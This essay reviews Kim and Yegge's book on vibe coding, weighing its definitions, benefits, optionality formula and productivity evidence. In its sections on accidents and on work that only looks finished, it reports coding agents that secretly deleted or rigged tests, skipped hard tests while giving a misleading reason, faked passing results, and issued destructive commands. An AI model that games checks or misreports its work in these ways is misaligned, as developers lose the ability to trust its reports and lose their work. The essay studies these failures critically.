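# Vibe Coding (2025) by Gene Kim and Steve Yegge: its main claims and how they hold up

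## What does the book mean by vibe coding?

In vibe coding, a person describes in everyday language what a program should do, and an AI system writes the code. Gene Kim and Steve Yegge's *Vibe Coding* (2025) is a guide to the practice for professional programmers and their managers. Its central advice is that developers should direct AI programs to write code instead of typing it by hand wherever they can, while staying answerable for the result. The subtitle begins "Building Production-Grade Software", which means software that customers or whole companies depend on, as opposed to a prototype or a hobby project.

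The book has four parts. In Part 1, Kim and Yegge argue for vibe coding. In Part 2, they explain how language models behave, including how they go wrong, and take the reader through some first sessions. Part 3 covers daily techniques, grouped by timescale, and Part 4 covers teams and companies.

### The authors and their commercial ties

Kim has studied technology organisations since 1999. He founded Tripwire, a security software company, and was its chief technology officer for thirteen years. He also founded IT Revolution, which published *Vibe Coding* on 21 October 2025. His books, among them *The Phoenix Project* and *The DevOps Handbook*, have sold over a million copies. Over six years, he and his colleagues surveyed more than 36,000 people in technical jobs to find out what works in software delivery, and published the results as the State of DevOps Reports. DORA, a research group at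 Google, continues that work. Kim says he was never an especially good programmer. He stopped writing production code in 1998 and returned to programming in 2016 with great difficulty.

Yegge spent nineteen years at Amazon and Google and has written over a million lines of production code. In 2022 he became head of engineering at Sourcegraph, a company that sells AI coding tools. He gave up that post in early 2024 to write code again, and was still an engineer there working on AI coding assistants while he wrote the book. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) had already raised this conflict of interest in *The Death of the Junior Developer*, a note on an essay by Yegge. He called Yegge "hardly an unbiased source" but added that Yegge's anecdotes matched his own experience.

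The foreword is by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who also has a product to sell. Anthropic makes Claude Code, which Kim and Yegge say quickly became very popular with developers in early 2025. Kim used it for the book's main example of fast work, and two of the enthusiasts quoted in the opening chapters are on the Claude Code team. Kim and Yegge are open about these connections, but much of the testimony in favour of the tools comes from people who make them.

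### From completion to agents

Kim and Yegge distinguish three steps in AI-assisted programming. The first, in 2021, was code completion, which GitHub's Copilot pioneered. The developer still wrote the program, but the editor proposed the rest of a line or block as they typed. Kim and Yegge cite research in which one group of programmers wrote a small web server with Copilot and another wrote one without it. Completion sped up some tasks by about 50%.

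Chat coding followed in 2023. The developer asks a model for code, one turn at a time. At first, developers had to copy each answer into the editor by hand. In 2024 Yegge named this way of working chat-oriented programming, or CHOP, and argued that models had only just become good enough for it.

Coding agents, the third step, edit the files themselves. Cognition AI announced an early one, Devin, in March 2024, but Kim and Yegge date the real change to the arrival of Claude Code in early 2025. In *Revenge of the junior developer*, an essay for Sourcegraph, Yegge describes a developer telling an agent to fix the bug in a certain ticket (an entry in a team's list of faults and requests). The agent works out how to open the ticket, searches the code for the cause, proposes a fix, writes and runs tests, and keeps making changes until they pass. It comes back to the developer when it needs permission,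 gets stuck or finishes. The essay also forecast that developers would run clusters of agents in parallel by late 2025 and whole fleets, under supervising agents, by early 2026. The first part of the forecast held up reasonably well. By October 2025 Willison was hearing from experienced engineers who ran several agents at once, and he had begun to do so himself.

### Two definitions and a quarrel

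The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a social media post in February 2025. He used it to describe talking to a coding tool, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting error messages back in without comment. If a bug persisted, he asked for random changes until it went away. He wrote that one could "forget that the code even exists" and judged the practice "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

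Kim and Yegge were then writing a book called *The CHOP Handbook*. In a talk the same month, *Why Coding By Hand Is Dead*, Yegge (2025) distinguished vibe coding from CHOP. He told the audience that vibe coding in Karpathy's sense was fun, but that nobody could run a company's production systems that way. CHOP added engineering discipline by requiring the developer to make the model explain its code, to understand that code, and to leave something other people can maintain.

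Within months Yegge had dropped the distinction. In the Sourcegraph essay he wrote that for him vibe coding "just means letting the AI do the work", whether the developer is paying attention to production code or relaxing with a prototype. The book follows this wider usage. Kim and Yegge write that vibe coding happens "whenever you're directing rather than typing", and in a footnote they treat the term as interchangeable with chat-oriented programming (CHOP), the book's original title. They call the professional version "vibe coding for grown-ups". It keeps the security reviews, the tests and the limits on how much damage one fault can do, and is in substance what Yegge had been calling CHOP in February.

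Throughout the book, the developer is compared to a head chef, and the AI agents to the sous chef and the cooks. A head chef does not dice every vegetable but is responsible for every plate, even when the sous chef overcooks the fish. Yegge had used the comparison in an earlier talk, when the method was still called CHOP. It fits agents better than it fitted chat, because a developer with several agents at work has to divide tasks among them, set standards and merge the results, as a team leader would.

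In May, before the book was out, Willison (2025) objected to its title in *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what “vibe coding” means*. He argued that the term covers only code whose author does not care what the code looks like, so production-grade software is "exactly what vibe coding is not". He added that people who will never become programmers need a book on how to vibe code safely, in Karpathy's sense, and that the obvious title for it was already taken.

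He suspected that Kim and Yegge had not read Karpathy's post to the end. That is unfair to Yegge, who admitted in his February talk that he had missed the ending at first, then read it to his audience, including the line about weekend projects. A better complaint is that Kim and Yegge quote the post at length in their first chapter but omit the sentence about weekend projects, which limits the post's scope.

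Kim and Yegge answer that you don't have to "turn your brain off" to vibe code. The developer will often be an active participant who oversees the AI and criticises its output. So they aren't recommending carelessness, but this does little to show that "vibe coding" means what they want it to mean. Amodei concedes in the foreword that the term is misleading, because a jokey name makes serious work look frivolous.

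By September, Addy Osmani had changed the title of his book, which Willison had also attacked, to *Beyond Vibe Coding*, while Kim and Yegge kept theirs. Willison (2025) welcomed Osmani's change and said his own earlier piece now felt "a bit mean".

Usage has since split. Programmers who write about the subject have kept the narrow sense. Willison (2025), in *Vibe engineering*, proposed that phrase for professionals who use AI and remain accountable for the software, which is very nearly the subject of Kim and Yegge's book, but the phrase did not catch on. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, complained that "vibe coding" had become a "suitcase term" for everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined workflow, and reported that Karpathy now suggested "agentic engineering" for the disciplined kind. Later that month Willison agreed that this name was winning. Both men had taken sides, so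 their accounts are not neutral. The dictionary publisher Collins, which made "vibe coding" its Word of the Year, defined it even more broadly than the book does, as any use of AI, prompted in natural language, to help write code (Kolirin, 2025, *‘Vibe coding’ named Collins Dictionary’s Word of the Year*).

The practices have also moved closer together. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production. He treats their output like a service from another team at a large company, whose code he would read only if something broke. This makes him uneasy because Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. If careful engineers stop reading all the code, reading it no longer distinguishes the two senses. The remaining difference is who answers for the result, and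 Kim and Yegge's definition has held up rather well on that point.

### FAAFO: the five benefits

Kim and Yegge sum up the value of vibe coding as FAAFO: fast, ambitious, autonomous, fun and optionality. In a footnote, they note that the acronym has no B for "better". They write that vibe coding does not automatically improve the code and that quality remains the developer's responsibility.

*Fast.* In 2024 Kim and Yegge built a tool that cuts clips out of podcasts and videos. It took them forty-seven minutes with chat coding alone, and Kim estimates that they would have needed two to three days by hand. They claim tenfold gains at times, but they consider speed one of the more superficial benefits, valuable mainly for its effect on the other four. They also admit exceptions, such as the hours Kim lost trying to get an AI to place captions correctly in a video.

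*Ambitious* means that projects that looked too hard become feasible, and jobs that were too small to bother with become worth doing. Cat Wu, product manager of Claude Code, describes customer support staff posting a bug and an engineer replying ten minutes later with a fix that Claude Code had made. She thinks the bug would otherwise have gone into a long backlog.

*Autonomous.* The word invites a misreading. It is the developer who becomes autonomous, in the sense of needing fewer other people; the benefit has nothing to do with how independently the AI acts. The authors' example is Rishabh Mehrotra, then head of AI at Sourcegraph, who had no budget for an intern and so built a prediction model alone with AI. He took half a day from concept to deployment, for what he reckoned had recently been a summer's work for an intern. (He was an expert in the field, which must have helped.)

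This benefit rests on an argument about how hard it is to coordinate people. If everyone in a group of n people may need to talk to everyone else, there are n(n−1)/2 lines of communication: 3 for three people, 45 for ten. Kim and Yegge give these two figures correctly but call the growth exponential. It is quadratic, so doubling a large team roughly quadruples the lines, whereas exponential growth would multiply them by a fixed factor with each new person. The argument still holds, since 45 lines are a burden. But the book also cites evidence that working independently can do harm. In Matt Beane's research on surgical robots, which let senior surgeons operate without assistants, the seniors overwhelmingly chose to work alone, and the juniors lost their chance to learn.

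Kim and Yegge say that vibe coding is *fun*. Yegge had put Wyvern, an online game he had worked on since 1995, into maintenance mode and told his doctor that he was done with coding. Three months later he told the doctor he was back. The book also cites a randomised trial in which 84% of developers reported positive changes in their daily work after using AI tools. Kim and Yegge describe the pleasure as addictive and compare it to a slot machine, with a small reward at each pull, which may not be much of a recommendation. Their *FAAFO Measurement Toolkit* (2025), a companion sheet from the publisher, lists "voluntary overtime on interesting problems" as a sign of engagement.

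Kim and Yegge call optionality possibly the most important of the five benefits. In finance, an option is the right but not the obligation to do something later. A developer who can build the same programming interface in three different designs in one afternoon and keep the best has something similar. Previously, a team might have spent weeks on a single design and been stuck with it.

### Does ten times the effort give ten times the options?

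The toolkit puts optionality into a formula:

option value = (N × K × σ) / t

N is the number of modules, the parts of a system that developers can change separately. K is the number of experiments they can run at the same time. σ (sigma) stands for the uncertainty and the possible benefit, and t is the time each experiment takes.

Suppose a web shop has four such modules, its developer can run three experiments at once, the value of the results typically varies by $10,000 either side of the average, and an experiment takes two days. The formula gives 4 × 3 × 10,000 / 2 = 60,000. This figure is in dollars per day, so it is a rate and not really a "value" in the financial sense. Running thirty experiments at once would raise it to 600,000, as would cutting the time per experiment from two days to about five hours. This is why Kim and Yegge claim that a tenfold improvement in any variable creates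 ten times more strategic options.

For the number of attempts, this is true of K and t almost by definition. Value doesn't grow in proportion, because the developer keeps only the best result, and each further try is less likely to beat the best so far. If results follow a normal distribution, the expected best of two tries is 0.56σ above the average, and the expected best of twenty is 1.87σ above it. In the shop example, those are gains of about $5,600 and $18,700, so ten times the tries bring 3.3 times the gain. Two hundred tries would raise the expected best only to about 2.75σ above the average. Extra tries add more when rare successes are far larger than all other results, but the formula is the same in both cases.

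The tenfold claim does hold for σ, since the expected gain grows in proportion to it, provided failures can be discarded with little loss. But σ describes how uncertain the work is, and a developer raises it by choosing riskier projects. Ten times as many modules (N) also give ten times the gain if each has as much at stake as before and gets as many tries. But if an existing system is cut into ten times as many independent pieces, and its total uncertainty stays the same and divides evenly among them, the gain grows with the square root of their number, to about 3.2 times as much.

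So quick experiments are useful, and the first few are the most useful. The formula leaves out the time someone spends comparing the twenty prototypes, unless t includes it.

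## What does a developer do when agents write the code?

Kim and Yegge compare a developer whose agents write the code to a head chef, who sets the kitchen's rules and sends back dishes that aren't good enough. The developer's jobs include comparing prototypes, setting coding standards, rejecting poor work, giving each new agent a workspace and instructions, running several agents at once on tasks that last from minutes to weeks, and merging their work when two of them have changed related code.

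Kim and Yegge noticed the change in how they used Git. For over a decade, they had used it for little more than saving their work. Once they had agents, they were copying single commits between branches (separate lines of work on the same code) and merging selected changes across three or more branches. Usually only teams need such operations, so Kim and Yegge concluded that vibe coding turns one person into a team. They also write that nobody can opt out, because a programmer working alone will nearly always lose to a well-managed team of agents. They support this forecast with a comparison to American football but give no data.

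The developer, as head chef, is responsible for everything the agents write. In the book's words, "Delegation of implementation doesn't mean delegation of responsibility". Users and managers expect the developer to stand behind every line, and it is no excuse that an AI wrote the part that broke. In chapter 12, Kim and Yegge go further and write that an organisation learns nothing from blaming AI, because when AI breaks things, the engineers aren't using it correctly (quoted in the blogger pbrazeale's 2026 notes on the book). That establishes who is responsible for a failure but doesn't explain why it happened, and the accidents in chapter 4 had several different causes.

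### Five accidents

Within two weeks of starting to use coding agents, Yegge assigned one to convert the automated tests of his game Wyvern. Without telling him, it disabled some tests, rigged others to pass, and deleted 80% of the test cases in one large suite. He learned of it from a colleague, after scores of further commits had been made on top of the deletion. His instruction, as he recalled it to Kim, was to take care of the tests, which is vague but can't sensibly be read as including deleting them.

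On another occasion, Kim clearly told an agent to read a file from the program's own resources directory and explained how. The agent instead wrote code that looked for the file on the computer's disk. This worked when Kim ran it from the project folder, but it would have failed if another program used the code as a library. He caught the mistake by inspecting the changes.

Yegge was more to blame for the loss of about 10,000 lines. The lines were a new client for Wyvern, which had taken weeks of work and cost about $1,000 in AI fees. The agent had created many branches with cryptic names, and Yegge told it to remove the "unneeded" ones, not realising that some held code nobody had merged into the main version. This deleted the client from his disk and from Bitbucket, the hosting service where he kept a second copy. He recovered it only because a terminal window was still open on a leftover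 copy.

Kim's trouble built up slowly. A tool he had made for drafting the book came to include an undivided 3,000-line function. The agent wrote the tangled code, but Kim kept adding features for as long as the tool worked. He needed twenty minutes to understand the three inputs of the function that saved his working files, and ten minutes later he had forgotten them. He spent three days breaking up the code and strengthening its tests.

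The fifth accident was a near miss. Luke Burton, an engineer and friend of Kim and Yegge, was building a tool to load new control software onto a computer-controlled milling machine. He was about to press Enter when he saw that the agent's next command would wipe the machine's storage. The text had scrolled by so fast that he almost missed it.

The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer instruction would have saved Yegge's branches, but it could not have helped Kim with the misplaced file, where only checking the result helped. Burton's case included a human approval step, which does little if the person approving isn't reading.

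Several early readers said these looked like rookie mistakes. Kim and Yegge replied that they were like people who had ridden horses for decades and then got into a racing car. That is partly fair, but protecting branches from deletion and checking what a commit removes were ordinary precautions long before agents.

### Work that only looks finished

Chapter 11 is about agents that only appear to satisfy a request, which Kim and Yegge call hijacking the reward function. In training, a model receives a numerical reward when its work passes some check, so it can learn to pass the check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. The model can continue to behave this way when developers use it after training, even though it no longer receives rewards.

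The book has informal names for the faults in agents' work. "Baby-counting" means leaving out part of a task, as when a developer asks for tests of ten functions and gets tests of eight. A "cardboard muffin" is work that the agent presents as complete but that has no real substance, such as a function that always returns the one answer its test expects. Kim and Yegge link such behaviour to constraints such as complex requirements or a nearly full context window. "Half-assing" means producing code that runs but is badly made. They write that models trained on the most elegant solutions still regularly produce tangled code that "gets the job done".

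Others have seen the same behaviour. Miles, who was building a compiler with Claude, noticed that it kept skipping hard tests and adding new ones. Claude first said that more tests gave a stronger signal. When Miles pointed to the list of skipped tests, Claude admitted that they reflected real faults, and that it had been adding easier tests instead of fixing those faults. Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) studied this more systematically in *EvilGenie*. They built programming tasks in which an agent could easily cheat by editing the test files or writing in the expected answers. They tested many models and the coding agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and observed explicit reward hacking.

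It is unclear how common this still is. Kim and Yegge report that Anthropic's Claude 4 models showed 65% less of it, but without the starting rate a developer can't tell how often it still happens. By April 2026 pbrazeale found the problem "all but gone" with OpenAI's Codex, but a commenter on the essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* says models still cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding. Both may be right about their own work, since tasks and tools differ so much.

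Agents may also be shifting from outright cheating to something milder. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that don't tamper with anything but stop after a few steps and hand over work that barely passes. Fu thinks this tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable, and that the cause is unclear. The behavior resembles half-assing, and a test suite offers little protection against it because the work passes the tests.

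In the foreword, Amodei calls such acts "misaligned", in quotation marks, and says Anthropic's researchers are trying to find out whether they come from error or from something like intention. He doesn't think most of these failures could lead to catastrophe while agents are only building software, but he expects coding agents to show early how AI might go wrong in bigger ways. The deleted tests are the strongest evidence for this, because Yegge would have used them to judge the agent's work and the agent damaged them without telling him. The same behavior would matter far more in a system more dangerous than a game. The lost branches are weaker evidence, since that agent did roughly what Yegge had asked.

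### The three developer loops

Part 3 of the book groups its remedies by how quickly a problem develops, then by whether they prevent, detect or correct it. The table shows a selection from the full list in the book's appendix, mostly in plainer words.

| Loop | Prevent | Detect | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner (seconds to minutes) | Save checkpoints often; keep tasks small; have the AI write specifications and tests | Verify the AI's claims yourself; write tests before the code | Repair the fault or roll back; take over by hand |
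| Middle (hours to days) | Write rules down; keep notes that restore an agent's memory; coordinate agents | Look for code nobody can understand; notice agents getting in each other's way | Try a minimal version that runs from end to end; automate repeated chores |
| Outer (weeks to months) | Don't break interfaces that other code relies on; keep workspaces apart; divide code into modules | Test every change automatically; notice when the AI has thrown things out | Recover lost work from a bad merge; deal with slow processes and poor architecture |

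In the inner loop, a checkpoint is a commit. Rolling back discards everything since the last one, so committing often limits the work lost to a mistake. AI-Assisted Software Development's *Three Developer Loops of Vibe Coding*, an unsigned summary of the framework, recommends committing every few minutes, four times as often as in traditional development. Developers should also run the tests themselves. In *Vibe Coding Failure Patterns and Solutions*, a companion guide, Kim and Yegge (2025) warn that agents may report passing tests when the code doesn't even compile, or when no tests exist. They advise never committing code based only on the agent's report.

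In the middle loop, an agent generally starts each new session without the contents of the last one, so the developer keeps standing rules in a file that the agent reads each time. Kim and Yegge's Memento Method adds notes on progress and current plans. They compare these notes to the tattoos in the film *Memento*, which a man uses to record facts because he cannot form new memories. Old notes can mislead an agent, so the guide recommends dating them and deleting finished plans.

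Agents also forget within a session. According to chapter 10, as pbrazeale quotes it, models given too much text start to lose details and ignore explicit instructions, and 2024 research found that reasoning got worse at just 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words. The companion guide suggests clearing the context window when it is half full. By April 2026 pbrazeale considered this problem largely solved too, so the exact threshold is probably more outdated than the advice to write things down.

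When several agents work at once, the guide recommends giving each its own Git branch and its own part of the code in the middle loop. For the outer loop, it recommends dividing the workspace clearly from the start. Otherwise the agents' changes get mixed together until nobody can tell which agent did what, which Kim and Yegge call a "stewnami". The guide also forbids agents to delete branches without a person's approval, and recommends sending copies to a remote server often and checking the backups. A remote copy alone would not have saved Yegge's 10,000 lines, because his remote copy vanished too. He needed either the approval rule or a backup the agent couldn't reach.

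Other writers use the same names differently. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, the loops are nested by size of task, from code through "stories" (small pieces of a feature) to whole features. ADI Pod's *The Middle Loop* uses that term for directing and reviewing agents.

### Deleted tests, from prevention to repair

Yegge could have combined these practices to avoid losing his tests. He could have had the agent convert a few at a time, with a commit after each batch and a written rule against deleting any. The agent could still have ignored the rule, as Kim's experience with the misplaced file shows, but small batches would have limited how much one bad step could destroy.

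Running the tests won't reveal the loss if an agent has deleted the failing ones, because the remaining tests all pass. The developer has to count the tests before and after, or check which test files a commit changes. Miles caught Claude by comparing the number of passing tests with the total and then reading the list of skipped ones. Lynch and Rosenfeld's benchmark includes a similar check that flags any edit to the test files.

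The repair depends on how soon the developer notices the problem. Yegge could have rolled back after one commit, but after scores of them a rollback would have discarded a lot of good work. The remaining option was to retrieve the old tests from Git's history and add them to the current code. Agents are good at this. In chapter 3, Kim and Yegge describe asking one to find test files lost somewhere in a hundred commits. It found them 43 commits back and restored them, along with the build settings they needed. Someone must then review the restored tests that fail, because some will reveal new faults and others will only be out of date.

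### How much to test and how much to delegate

Nobody can check everything this closely, so chapter 16 has a table for deciding how thoroughly to test. Kim and Yegge base the mix of white-box and black-box testing on the risk and on how well the developer knows the technology. White-box testing uses knowledge of the code's inner workings, which usually requires reading the code, while black-box testing checks only inputs and outputs.

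| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Know the technology well | Exhaustive testing, both white-box and black-box | Light testing of both kinds |
| Know the technology poorly | Deep black-box testing; a person spot-checks the code and AI examines it heavily | Black-box only: let the AI write some tests, then see that the output looks right |

The low-risk, unfamiliar case comes close to vibe coding in Karpathy's sense, which seems harmless for a weekend project. I worry more about high-risk work with unfamiliar technology, where the person responsible for every line can check only a sample of them and relies on one AI to inspect another's work. The table describes this realistically, but a company might do better to find someone who knows the technology.

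Chapter 12 has a section on "how much rope to give AI", but the main considerations already appear in chapter 4, which advises developers to delegate small, well-defined tasks with a clear and checkable measure of success, and to watch more closely when the task is new, complex or high-impact. The developer's skill matters too. In their conference talk *2026*, Yegge and Kim (2025) compared a coding agent to a power saw, which does impressive work in practised hands and serious damage in unpractised ones. LeadDev's *When you should delegate to AI (and when you shouldn't)* (2026) has a stricter rule, which is to delegate only work that is verifiable, low-risk and boring, and whose completion is easy to define.

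Any rule of this kind needs an exception for work on the checks. Yegge's test conversion might have passed either rule because it was dull and fairly well defined and looked easy to verify, but the tests were themselves the means of verification.

### Does faster code need faster feedback?

Kim and Yegge argue in chapter 7 that if agents produce code ten times as fast, feedback must speed up at least as much. They say in a footnote that feedback must run at least twice as fast as the system it controls, and they mistakenly attribute this rule to the Nyquist stability criterion. That criterion uses a system's response to different frequencies to determine whether it will remain stable once its output feeds back into its input. The factor of two comes from the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, which states that reconstructing a signal exactly requires sampling it at more than twice its highest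 frequency. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone can control the system. The show notes for a later podcast interview, Tech Lead Journal's *Gene Kim*, link to both results.

Suppose a team makes 5 commits a day and checks its software thoroughly every 5 days. A fault can then have up to 25 commits on top of it before anyone notices. At 50 commits a day, that rises to 250, and the team must check every half day to bring it back to 25. A team that speeds up therefore has to check proportionally more often to keep the same limit on how much work it may have to undo, and each check must be quick enough to fit the shorter interval.

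Some evidence supports fast feedback. In the State of DevOps surveys, fast feedback from automated testing and release was one of the strongest predictors of a team's performance. Those surveys came before coding agents and show only correlation.

It is also easier to work quickly when the agent gets feedback directly. Yegge had been describing to the agent what was wrong with his game's screens. Then he connected it to Puppeteer, a tool that controls a web browser, so that it could inspect the screens and correct its own mistakes. In the interview, Kim describes the developer's job as arranging this kind of direct feedback.

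But fast feedback is little help if it checks the wrong thing. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Babysitting the Agent*, had an agent redesign some web pages. All 543 automated tests passed, the screenshots looked fine, and he merged the change. On the live site, the main image was a black rectangle and the cards on the index page didn't respond to clicks. He had been adding an automatic check after each earlier failure, but each check caught only one kind of fault and the agent then produced another, so he still ends up opening the page and clicking around.

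### Can anyone read it all?

According to show notes for the Platform Engineering Podcast, Yegge produces 12,000 lines of production-ready code a day. To read that in eight hours, he would have to get through a line every 2.4 seconds without a break. Kim's best-documented burst of work was 4,176 lines in four days, or about 130 lines an hour over eight-hour days. A person could review code with some care at that pace, but human review is impossible at Yegge's. The kitchen comparison hides this difficulty because a chef can taste a sauce in seconds, while code may take longer to understand than an agent took to write it.

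The volume is growing well beyond these two. Willison (2026) reported in October that, by GitHub's figure, 220 million pull requests were being merged a month, after a steep recent rise. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, and developers usually review code at this stage. The figure doesn't show how many of the requests anyone read. Developers also don't seem ready to trust the code without checking it. daily.dev's *Where Do Humans Fit in AI-Assisted Software Development* cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools, but trust in the tools' output remained low.

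The same article describes a way out that it calls working "on the loop", in which developers design the specifications, tests and feedback that guide the agents instead of reviewing every piece of output. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a precedent from before coding agents, a team of logic designers and test engineers that had no code review by default and relied on constant automated testing. But a lone developer with a dozen agents doesn't have that team's testing specialists.

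AI can take on part of the reading. *EvilGenie* found that language models acting as judges were highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating, and that extra tests hidden from the agent improved detection only slightly. A person still needs to review the ambiguous cases, and any code where a mistake would do serious harm. Kim and Yegge say that developers should scrutinise every line of security code for software that customers log in to. For much of the other code, a developer producing thousands of lines a day can honestly vouch only for the checks it went through, not for each line.

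## How large are the productivity gains, and what must a company change to get them?

Kim and Yegge report a feeling, which they say other developers share, that vibe coding can "at times" make a person ten times as productive as coding by hand. This claim is hard to refute because it describes a feeling and applies only some of the time. They are more definite elsewhere. In the glossary, they apply the tenfold figure to "leaf nodes", small tasks that need no further division. On page 96, as quoted by pbrazeale, they write that chat coding might bring a speed-up of 50–100%, and that agents can raise this to five to ten times. Boris Cherny, the technical lead of Claude Code, says his own gain is only twofold.

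A tenfold gain on one task also raises a developer's total output by much less than tenfold. In a footnote, Kim and Yegge anticipate the objection that developers spend only about 25% of their time writing code, and twice as much reading it. Suppose a 40-hour week includes ten hours of writing code, and agents cut those ten hours to one. The week's work now takes 31 hours, so the developer is about 1.3 times as productive. Kim and Yegge answer that AI helps with many of the other activities too, which is true, but a tenfold gain overall would require it to cut the time spent on all of them, including reading, testing and meetings, by about the same factor.

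### Kim's four days

The main evidence for the tenfold claim is a tool that Kim built in late May 2025, less than 72 hours before the manuscript was due. He wanted to fetch any chapter or section with one command instead of copying passages into a language model by hand. He had written a program in 2022 to read the manuscript's format but no longer remembered how it worked, and he asked Claude Code to build on it. After 52 minutes the main functions mostly worked. Over four days, in breaks from editing, he produced 4,176 lines of code with 251 prompts and 35 commits. He calculated that this was 16 times his historical average and five times his previous best day.

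The introduction calls this "over 4,000 lines of production code", but chapter 1 counts only 2,331 lines of production code and 1,845 lines of tests. The tool was also used to edit one book, which falls short of the production-grade software described in the subtitle.

Kim (2025), in *The Last 80 Hours Of Editing the “Vibe Coding” Book*, published the prompts and explained the comparison. He counts 261 prompts there and gives the number of commits as both 32 and 35, but the exact counts don't matter here. The baseline is his earlier work in the same repository (the store of a project's code and its history), which keeps the programmer and the project roughly constant. The comparison with his best day may even understate the gain, because he worked all day then and only during breaks this time.

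Kim chose this example because the total stunned him when he checked the repository, wondering whether an ordinary developer could also write a thousand lines a day. Cases chosen for their striking numbers overstate the usual gain. The project also has no control, since nobody knows what Kim would have built in those four days without AI, or whether he would have started at all. The case is decent evidence that such bursts happen, which is enough to support a claim qualified by "at times", but it doesn't show how often they happen.

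Lines of code are a weak measure of productivity, because the same function can take twenty lines or two hundred. The largest of the first five commits in Kim's log added 470 lines, after a session of over two hours that ended with the tests passing for Claude Code but not for Kim. The next commit added another 127 lines to try to fix this. The tangled function in his drafting tool would also have counted as 3,000 lines of progress. His test suite grew nearly sixfold during the four days. Adding tests is good practice, but it means some of the extra lines reflect a change in what he wrote as well as in how fast he wrote it.

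### What companies reported

The gains in the book's two company cases are far smaller. Fernando Cornago, who is responsible for nearly a thousand developers at Adidas, first tried an AI assistant in early 2024, and 90% of the developers hated it. Kim and Yegge blame the tools of the time. In a second pilot, with 700 developers, 70% became 20–30% more productive, as measured by commits, pull requests and how fast they delivered features. They also reported 50% more "Happy Time", the time spent on coding, analysis and design rather than meetings and troubleshooting, and 91% said they wouldn't want to work without the tool.

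These figures come from Cornago's own conference talks. Chapter 6 mentions no comparison group, so other changes at Adidas during the same period may account for part of the gain. The results also predate coding agents, which Kim and Yegge call "10x more powerful and addictive" without giving a measurement.

Booking.com, which has more than 3,000 developers, got the tools from Sourcegraph, Yegge's employer, and the book's source is a talk the two companies gave together. Booking.com's developers submitted 30% more merge requests (another name for pull requests), and each request was 70% smaller. If both figures describe the same developers, the total amount of code they submitted fell to 39% of what it had been (1.3 × 0.3), so measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a large drop. This isn't necessarily bad, because small changes are easier to review, and review times did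 fall. But the rise in merge requests may only mean that developers were dividing their work into smaller pieces.

Kim has since collected more dramatic stories. In the Tech Lead Journal podcast interview, about a month after publication, he describes Tapabrata Pal of Fidelity, whose team estimated that an internal application would take eight months. Pal wrote it himself with AI in about ten days, and it went into production. That is about 24 times faster, but it compares a busy team's estimate with the time Pal actually took.

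The travel company Travelopia came closer to a fair test by having two teams rewrite its payment platform, one of them with AI. The AI team was slower at first and had only just caught up at around six weeks. Travelopia ended the comparison then, when only the AI team was willing to put its version into production.

### The DORA anomaly

Kim and Yegge also cite a finding against their case from DORA's 2024 report: each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7% lower stability (more outages and slower recovery) and 1.5% lower throughput (less frequent releases and longer waits for each change). DORA suggested that AI makes it easy to write a lot of code at once, which leads to larger, riskier changes. If so, Booking.com's merge requests became less risky as they shrank.

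Kim and Yegge call this survey result the "DORA anomaly", because in their own experience vibe coding can raise throughput and preserve stability. The name implies that the survey is the exception. The result is only a correlation and predates coding agents, but Kim helped develop the method behind it, so he can't easily dismiss it and doesn't try to. In early 2025, he and Yegge began joint research with DORA on what explains the difference.

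DORA's 2025 report found that AI adoption now goes with higher throughput but still with greater instability, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. So Kim and Yegge were right to expect the slowdown to disappear, but the extra outages remain, and for production-grade software they matter more than the slowdown did.

### Experiments and their limits

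The research nonprofit METR (2026) has run two experiments on this question. In the first, from February to June 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers listed real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed they had saved 20%. The slowdown is now out of date because it reflects the tools of early 2025. The developers' misjudgement still matters, since much of the evidence for large gains consists of people's own estimates.

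The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results of both trials as speeds, with the tenfold claim for comparison. The brackets contain confidence intervals, the ranges in which the true averages plausibly lie.

| | Change in time per task with AI | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 times |
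| Second trial, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 times |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 times |
| Tenfold claim | −90% | 10 times |

METR considers the second trial unreliable and its estimates probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others ran several agents at once and did something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

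One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take twenty hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. If that estimate was right, the trial left out tasks with the tenfold gains that Kim and Yegge have in mind.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports savings of that size. From records of Claude Code sessions in January 2026, METR estimates that seven of its technical staff did their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. METR treats this as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower, because people who save 90% of the time on a task probably don't create ten times as much value.

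AI changes which tasks people take on, so the speedup on a task can be larger than the gain in value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. If the dashboard was worth only two hours of the researcher's time, nobody would have built it by hand. The researcher has worked ten times as fast but produced only twice the value of an ordinary hour's work. Kim's manuscript tool is a similar case, since he had wanted it for months but never thought it worth the effort.

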